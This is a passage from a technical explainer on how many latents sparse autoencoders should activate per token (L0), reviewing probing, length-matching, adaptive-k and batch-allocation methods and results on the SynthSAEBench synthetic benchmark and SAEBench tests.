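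The amount of training is another possible cause. With 500 million tokens and 32,768 latents, the average latent fires about 3 million times during training at an L0 of 200, but only about 150,000 times at an L0 of 10, so latents at a low L0 have fewer examples to learn from. Training the sparser SAEs for longer would show whether the best L0 falls.

The best L0 may also depend on the design of the probe. For layer 20, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each probe use 16 latents. Such a probe can combine several latents if an SAE splits a property between them, while a probe with one latent needs a single latent for the whole property. The task may matter too. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b's layers. That half includes layers 5 and 12, where the newer work gives an L0 of 200 or more. The SAEs also differed in type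 and width, so the tasks may not account for the whole gap. But if each criterion measured the number of features the network uses, we would expect the two results to be closer.

Probing therefore finds the best L0 for a particular set of tasks, type of probe and type of SAE. Decoder similarity doesn't depend on a task, so its agreement with probing is the main reason to think that an L0 of 200 also reflects something about the network. But both measurements come from the same SAEs, so any problem with training them at a low or high L0 could affect both. The evidence would be stronger if the two still agreed at other SAE widths, and if the probing peak stayed near 200 for probes with 1 latent and with 64.

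## Methods that set a different number for each token

L0 is an average over tokens. If L0 is 200, half the tokens could have 50 active latents and the other half 350. A network might have a definite number of active features on each token, even if that number varies from token to token.

Suppose a comma has 3 active features and the surname "Curie" has 9, all perpendicular and of magnitude 1. If we train a TopK SAE with k = 6, the average, k is wrong for both tokens. On the comma, three extra latents can fire, picking up only noise or overlaps between directions. On "Curie", three features have no active latent, so the reconstruction misses a third of the activation's squared length.

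*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a fixed k can also switch a latent off because others outrank it, even if the activation vector still contains evidence for it. Rephrasing a sentence can cause this if the new wording raises another latent above the cutoff.

BatchTopK relaxes the limit by fixing only the average across a batch. Other methods try to work out the number from the token itself.

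### Matching the length of the vector

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, propose a rule based on the length of the activation vector. If x is a sum of features f with magnitudes m, its squared length is

‖x‖² = Σᵢ mᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} mᵢmⱼ cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)

When the features are perpendicular, every cosine is zero and only the first sum remains, as in Pythagoras' theorem. When they are nearly perpendicular, the second sum should be small. We can therefore add latents in order of activation, largest first, until the square root of the sum of their squared activations is as close as possible to the length of x.

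Suppose a token's activation vector is the sum of three perpendicular features with magnitudes 3, 2 and 1, so its length is √14, or about 3.742. The encoder gets these three magnitudes right but also assigns a false activation of 0.3 to a fourth latent.

| Latents kept | Length of the activations | Gap to 3.742 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 3.606 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 3.742 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.754 | 0.012 |

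The rule correctly keeps three latents. But it needs accurate activations, because weak features barely change the length. If every activation is 10 per cent too high, two latents give the length closest to 3.742. If every activation is 10 per cent too low, even all four give a length below 3.742, so the rule keeps the false one too.

Overlap between features also biases the count. If two features of magnitude 1 have a cosine of 0.5, their sum has a squared length of 3, but their squared magnitudes add up to only 2, so the rule adds extra latents. If the cosine is −0.5, the squared length is 1, and the rule stops after one latent.

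Small overlaps cause little error if they are random. For 200 features of magnitude 1 in 2,304 dimensions, the squared length would typically be within about 6 of 200. But if the average cosine between active features were 0.01, the squared length would be 598, and the rule would give a count about three times too high for features of that size. This could easily happen in a language model, since related concepts often occur together and plausibly have similar directions.

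Lee and colleagues prove a bound on this error. The sum of the squared magnitudes must lie between ‖x‖² / (1 + μ(h − 1)) and ‖x‖² / (1 − μ(h − 1)), where h is the number of latents and μ is the dictionary's mutual coherence. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so by Welch's bound μ is at least 0.035 and μ(h − 1) is at least 429. The second denominator is then negative, so there is no upper limit, and the lower limit is less than ‖x‖² / 400. The same proof works with the number of active latents in place of h, but it still gives no upper limit when more than 29 latents are active.

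Matching the length also can't show that the dictionary is right. For the red triangle at (3, 3), the squared coordinates on the "red" and "triangle" axes sum to 9 + 9 = 18. In a dictionary with the two diagonals, "red plus triangle" and "red minus triangle", they sum to 18 + 0 = 18. Both sums equal the squared length, but the first dictionary has two active directions and the second has only one.

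The rule in effect sets an error tolerance of zero, even though it appears not to need one. When the directions are perpendicular, the lengths match only if the error is zero. On a token with a long tail of weak features, matching the lengths would require counting the whole tail, along with any noise.

### Counts above the number of dimensions

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. To the training loss, they added the squared difference between the length of x and the length of the latent activations, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 1/32, the average L0 was 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 on the three layers, and the normalized mean squared error was about 0.0002 on each.

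These counts are far above the tens or low hundreds that most researchers use, and more than twice the 768 dimensions of the activation vectors. With that many latents active, their directions are linearly dependent, so infinitely many other combinations of them give the same vector. An L0 of 2,000 is therefore unlikely to be the number of features GPT-2 uses.

The ordinary TopK SAEs in the same experiment suggest a probable explanation. On layer 6, their error fell from 0.0089 at k = 512 to 0.00017 at k = 1,024, and then stopped falling. The error curve has a real knee, but it appears where k passes the number of dimensions. TopK with k = 1,024 reconstructed layer 6 about as well as the length-matching SAE did with twice as many active latents.

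Lee and colleagues report that their SAE had the lowest reconstruction error on layers 6 and 8. On layer 6 its error was 0.000164, compared with 0.000165 for BatchTopK, a difference that could easily be chance. On layer 8 the version with the lowest error used λ = 1/24, not 1/32. The comparison covered only reconstruction, so it gives no evidence that the latents were easier to interpret or closer to the network's features.

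The aim was to avoid having to tune k, but the count depends on λ instead. These are the results for layer 6:

| λ | L0 | Normalized mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |
| 1/24 | 2,132 | 0.00021 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

An L0 of 315 is closer to normal practice, but its error is twice that of a TopK SAE with only 32 active latents. On layers 7 and 8, L0 was less sensitive to λ, falling from about 2,400 to about 1,550 over the same range. Lee and colleagues took the value 1/32 from common practice for other auxiliary losses and say it is an open question why other values do worse.

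### Predicting the number from the text

Another approach is to estimate how complex a text is and allow more latents for complex ones. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation vector of the text's last token. For Gemma-2-2b, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings. A formula converts the predicted score c into a number of latents:

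k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(c/10 − 0.5)))

The researchers set the limits k_min and k_max to 20 and 320, and the steepness s to 6. A text with a predicted score of 4.26 gets 137 latents. If we raise k_max to 640, the same text gets 262 latents.

The average k for Gemma-2-2b was 214, which looks like support for the estimate of about 200 by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. But it moves with the upper limit:

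| Limits | Range of k used | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 320 | 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 20 to 480 | 132 to 435 | 313 | 0.768 |
| 20 to 640 | 170 to 579 | 415 | 0.789 |

The average is about two-thirds of the upper limit each time, so the match with 200 is a coincidence of the settings.

The method could still give more latents to the texts that need more. Yao and colleagues found that, at the same average L0, it reconstructed activations better than SAEs with a fixed k. However, they trained all the SAEs in the comparison on only 250,000 activation vectors, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million tokens.

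It is also unclear how much k should vary. Raising the steepness from 2 to 12 widened the range of k across the test texts from 143–225 to 58–315, but explained variance hardly changed (0.738 and 0.742). If complex texts had several times as many active features as simple ones, we would expect the wider range to help more.

Complexity for a reader may not be the right quantity for choosing k. The rating instructions mention the number of distinct concepts, but also word length, sentence length and the share of sentences in the passive voice. One physics passage rated 9.1 got a k of 298, but only 242 latents had a positive activation on it.

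Two newer methods don't use complexity ratings. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate k for each input. In the paper's illustration, a picture of a flying eagle gets fewer latents than one of a man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax. In its standard form, this function subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining scores add up to 1.

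With sparsemax, scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 leave three active latents, while scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 leave one. Multiplying the first set by 10 also leaves one. The count therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their relative sizes, and an SAE could learn different scales under different training settings.

### Sharing a fixed total between tokens

A third approach fixes the total number of activations in a batch and lets the number per token vary. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes two ways to divide the total. Mutual Choice is nearly the same as BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at about the same time. Feature Choice gives each latent a quota and activates it on the tokens where its raw activation is highest.

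The three latents in the earlier example have raw activations of 5, 4 and 0.5 on one token and 3, 0.4 and 0.3 on another. If the two tokens share a total of three activations, Mutual Choice keeps the three largest, which leaves two active latents on the first token and one on the second. Feature Choice with a quota of one token per latent activates all three latents on the first token and none on the second, even though the second has an activation of 3. If the latents' quotas are instead two, one and zero tokens, Feature Choice gives the same result as Mutual Choice.

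Ayonrinde bases the quotas on a Zipf curve, in which the i-th most common latent fires at a rate proportional to 1/(i + β), with β around 6.8 for GPT-2 small. The curve closely fitted firing rates in Gao and colleagues' existing SAEs, except among the rarest latents. Giving every latent the same quota scored more than 10 per cent worse on a measure of how well the model still predicts text.

If the network's features followed the same curve, the average number of active features would keep growing slowly with dictionary width, as in the earlier 1/i example. But the curve describes latents in trained SAEs, so it is only weak evidence about the network's features.

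In both methods, the researcher chooses the average L0. Ayonrinde used SAEs with 4 to 32 times as many latents as GPT-2 small has dimensions, and set 0.8 per cent of them to be active, which gives an average L0 of about 25 for the narrowest SAE and 197 for the widest. Feature Choice also needs the shape of the quota curve.

At the same L0, both methods preserved the model's predictions better than TopK. Together with the AdaptiveK results, this is reasonable evidence that some tokens need more latents than others, but it doesn't show how many a given token needs. During training, the same token can get a different number of latents in different batches because it competes with different tokens. For use after training, Ayonrinde suggests replacing the competition with a fixed threshold, which removes the dependence on the batch but still reflects the chosen average.

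GPT-2's beginning-of-text marker has exactly the same activation vector every time, so a single latent could reconstruct it. The SAE used about 10. Although this was low enough for the markers to form a separate low peak in the distribution of active latents per token, it shows that keeping the largest activations isn't the same as finding the fewest latents that could reconstruct the vector.

### Growth along a text

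If each token has its own number of active features, that number might rise as a text goes on, because later tokens have more context to represent. In the AdaptiveK results on Gemma-2-9B, k rises slightly, from 267 at the 10th token to 285 at the 200th and 290 at the 1,000th. But AdaptiveK sets k from a predicted complexity score, so these results show only that the predicted score rises.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for growth without using an SAE. They ran texts from the Pile through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and collected the activation vectors at each position, such as the 50th token of every text. They scaled the vectors to length one and estimated

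effective dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between vectors from two different texts)

The measure equals k if the vectors spread their variation equally over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the text in both models, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the vectors within each text. They conclude that activations become denser as a text goes on and that the number of concepts needed to explain them changes with context.

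However, the measure describes a collection of texts at one position rather than a single vector. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features and each text has exactly one active, chosen at random. Two texts share a feature 1 per cent of the time, so the effective dimension is 100, even though each vector has only one active feature. If every text had all 100 features active at equal strength, the vectors would be identical and the effective dimension would be 1.

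The rise could therefore mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on, with no change in the number of active features per token. The shuffled comparison doesn't rule this out, because shuffling mixes early and late tokens at every position. Counting the active latents of a JumpReLU SAE at each position would be a more direct test, since its thresholds are the same at every position. But latents may not match features one to one, and part of any rise in the count could come from interference between features.

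## A large synthetic benchmark with a known answer

The toy experiments that best supported a correct L0 used at most 50 features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger dataset for comparing SAEs, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each vector has 34 active features on average, so the true L0 is 34.

### How the benchmark makes its data

To make a vector, the program draws one random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. Each feature's threshold determines how often it is on, from 40 per cent of vectors for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest. The random numbers are weakly correlated, so some features are on together more often than by chance and others less often. The average magnitude of an active feature ranges from 5 for the most common to 4 for the rarest.

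Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. If "animal" had the children "dog" and "bird", a vector could contain only one of them.

The features overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a typical feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2b. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors with the true labels still detected the 4,096 most common features almost perfectly, so missing information can't explain why an SAE fails to find them.

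### How many of the common features are active

The benchmark's recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. In the earlier toy data, the best L0 for a narrow SAE was the average number of active features among those it had room for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't give this number for the benchmark, but we can estimate it from the firing rates.

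The 128 roots contribute about 8.2 active features per vector. Their children are common enough that an active root nearly always has one active child, and it can't have more than one, so the children contribute slightly less, about 7.3. The grandchildren contribute about the same as the children. These three generations make up 2,688 of the 4,096 features. The other 1,408 are great-grandchildren and contribute about 2.3, for a total of about 25. The same method gives 34.5 for all 16,384 features, close to the reported 34.

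If the best L0 depends on the number of active features, we would expect it to be near 25 for an SAE that learns the most common features, or possibly near 34.

### A score for directions and a score for firing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the dictionary's quality with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). This is the average absolute cosine that Song and colleagues used to compare two SAEs, but here it pairs each latent with a different true feature. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score around 0.15, because each would lie fairly close to one of the 16,384 features by chance.

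The other score is F1, which Klotz and colleagues used for image labels, applied here to true features. Its two parts are precision, the fraction of a latent's firings on which its feature is really active, and recall, the fraction of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active on 100 vectors. A latent that fires on 80 of them and nowhere else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. If the latent instead fires on 150 vectors, including 98 of those 100, recall rises to 0.98 but precision falls to 0.65, and F1 falls to 0.78. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

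### Where the scores peak

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each L0. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision got worse. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 among the SAEs, about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.974.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how F1 and MCC change with L0 across 35 SAEs of the same five types. For L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs, F1 was highest at an L0 of 15 and fell steadily above that. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC either rose gently over the whole range or levelled off, so it had no clear peak for any type.

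No score peaks at 34, and only the F1 of Matryoshka SAEs peaks near 25. Even that match may be partly accidental. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the lower scores of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0s to dead latents, which became more common at an L0 of 15, so better training might move the peak lower.

The other four types don't necessarily rule out 25, because F1 gives every latent equal weight while L0 depends mostly on the common ones. In the estimate above, the 640 roots and children account for about 15.5 of the 25 active features, but an SAE would need only 16 per cent of its latents for them. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of the 4,096 common features:

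| L0 | Errors | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The 640 most common latents miss 10 firings per vector | 0.93 |
| 25 | None | 1.00 |
| 45 | The other 3,456 latents add 20 false firings per vector | 0.57 |

F1 still peaks at 25 here, but an L0 that is too low reduces F1 much less than one that is too high. Absorption causes errors like those in the first row, because it turns off a parent's latent when a child is active. Real SAEs also make other errors, which could easily move the peak down to 15.

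The rise in MCC is harder to reconcile with the toy data, where raising L0 from the correct 11 to 18 turned many latents into mixtures. This may be because the benchmark's SAEs are so narrow. About nine of the 34 active features have no latent of their own, so extra active latents can help reconstruct those features even if the latents for common features are already correct. Training SAEs with 16,384 latents over the same range of L0s would test this and show whether MCC then peaks at an L0 of 34.

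Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for their further experiments because it seemed to suit most of the SAEs. This agrees with the estimated count, but it could equally be a compromise between a score that falls with L0 and one that rises. The benchmark's scores don't include decoder similarity, so we can't tell whether that measure would point to 25, 34 or some other number in data this complex.

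### How Matching Pursuit fits overlap

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction on the benchmark but poor MCC and F1. They choose their active latents one at a time. At each step, the SAE finds the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the vector, then subtracts that latent's contribution. An ordinary SAE scores all its latents once, on the original vector.

To see how overlap between features affects the SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the same features have to overlap more. Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more of the variance, even though their MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs explained less, as we might expect.

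The researchers conclude that these SAEs exploit chance overlaps. A rough calculation shows how this can happen, using a random vector that contains no features and 4,096 random directions. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest direction typically has a cosine of about 0.10 with the vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 1 per cent of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the closest cosine is about 0.23, and one step removes more than 5 per cent. A Matching Pursuit SAE can repeat this at every step, reducing the error with latents whose features are absent.

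The SAE with the lower error can therefore be worse at finding the features, as in the smaller toy data. These chance overlaps also complicate the search for the fewest latents that reach a given error, because a better search may find more accidental fits.

### Results at 20 and 100 active latents

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs on this benchmark, using one value of k below 34 and one above. It scored them by the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent.

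| SAE type | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four types matched the features better with 100 active latents than with 20, even though 100 is 66 above the true L0 and 20 is only 14 below it. This supports the earlier advice to start with L0 too high.

Two points can't show whether there is a peak, or where it is. The TopK score could rise to 0.95 at k = 34 and then fall to 0.825 at 100, or it could rise all the way to 100 and beyond. The results are therefore consistent with a best L0 of 34 but aren't evidence for it. They would only rule out a score that depends solely on the distance from 34, with too many latents as harmful as too few.

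The scores also aren't directly comparable with the MCC results, because several features can share the same closest latent, whereas MCC requires a different feature for each latent. The SAEs may also have been wider. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would represent four features on average. A direction halfway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so the average over all the features could hardly be much above 0.5. A TopK score of 0.825 implies that either the dictionary was wider or the average covered fewer features, and either would affect which L0 we should expect to be best.

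TopK also did best on the paper's own toy data, where every SAE had the correct width and target L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

### Random directions on real activations

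For language models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. *Sanity Checks* examined whether these tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that is largely random. It compared four versions of an SAE with about 74,000 latents, all trained for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The first was an ordinary SAE, the second kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the third kept its encoder weights fixed. In the fourth, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

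They compared the four versions on explained variance, on probing with a single latent, and on a test of causal editing. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
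|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Another test measured how well a language model's descriptions of latents predict when those latents fire. The soft-frozen SAE also did well here, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE. The researchers conclude that good scores on the usual tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

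Fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. For comparison, the trained SAEs in Chanin's set had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79 on the synthetic benchmark. The fixed decoder is a stricter test, and its reconstruction and editing scores were much lower.

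However, its probing score was not much lower. At an L0 of 225, close to the estimate of 200 for this model, BatchTopK SAEs with trained decoder directions and those with directions fixed at random both scored 0.70 on probing. So a good probing score doesn't show that the decoder directions match the network's features. If fixed-decoder SAEs also probed best at an L0 near 200, better dictionary directions could not explain the peak that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong*. Repeating their probing tasks on such SAEs would settle this.

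### How reliable the usual tests are

Many researchers use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to compare language-model SAEs. Chanin checked how noisy six of these tests are, whether their scores improve as an SAE trains, and, where possible, whether they agree with the true features of the synthetic benchmark.

To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. He then calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ, if each is tested once, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

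| Test | Average score | Spread as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

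The last two tests switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

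Both tests also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents switched off, their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the synthetic data, with the true directions and activations. Spurious correlation removal with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, that test's scores had a correlation of −0.64 with MCC. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents had almost no correlation with MCC. Chanin recommends against using either test.

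Probing on 113 datasets did best overall. Chanin credits the number of datasets, which averages out the peculiarities of any one of them, and the use of held-out data to set the strength of the classifiers' regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. The test also separated types of SAE more clearly than the version with five datasets.

Chanin showed its limits by comparing four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds. With 16 latents per classifier, a different SAE scored best for each seed. *Sparse but Wrong* also used 16 latents for its probing results on layer 20 of Gemma. SAEs with very different L0s should be easier to tell apart than these four, but small differences around a broad peak could easily be noise.

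### Choosing L0 by benchmark

On the synthetic data, most types of SAE get their best F1 score at an L0 of 15, and often their best MCC at the highest L0 tested. The L0 of the best-scoring SAE therefore depends more on the choice of score than on the true L0 of 34, even though the data was built to have one.

Probing accuracy tends to agree with MCC. Chanin made 92 probing tasks from the synthetic features. On the tasks about features the SAE had room for, the correlation of probing accuracy with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87, while its correlation with F1 was lower, between −0.22 and 0.51. Chanin explains that a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false firings that lower F1. Some of the agreement with MCC might also come from L0, because the SAEs had L0s from 15 to 45, and probing accuracy and MCC could both rise with L0 for different reasons.

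*Sparse but Wrong* used the same large collection of probing tasks on Gemma and found that results got worse at L0s well above 200. If probes can ignore weak false firings, those firings alone are unlikely to explain the decline. The latents more likely became worse at separating the properties, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue.

But probing uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that every latent had the wrong one, its probing scores didn't change beyond the noise. A probing peak can therefore show that latents fire in more useful patterns at some L0, but not that their decoder directions are right. The estimate of 200 depends on decoder similarity for evidence about the directions.

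### Features that exist by construction

All the results on SynthSAEBench assume that activations are made of discrete linear features, which would have to be true of a language model for it to have a true L0. As in the smaller toy data, the program builds its vectors from such features, so the number 34 is part of the design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy would be realistic. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

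Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's AI model Claude improved SAEs on this data, but the researchers had not yet verified how well the improvements transfer to language models.

The standard data also has a clear gap between "on" and "off", because active features have typical magnitudes of 4 to 5 and most vary little around them. In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let magnitudes vary much more, with standard deviations of up to 10. MCC rose, but F1 fell for every type of SAE because weak firings were hard to distinguish from overlaps with other features.

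At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the magnitudes would be negative before the program replaces them with zero. Under the paper's definition, these features still count as firing, although they add nothing to the vector. The recorded number of active features would include many that no SAE could detect, and leaving them out would lower the true L0 without changing the vectors.
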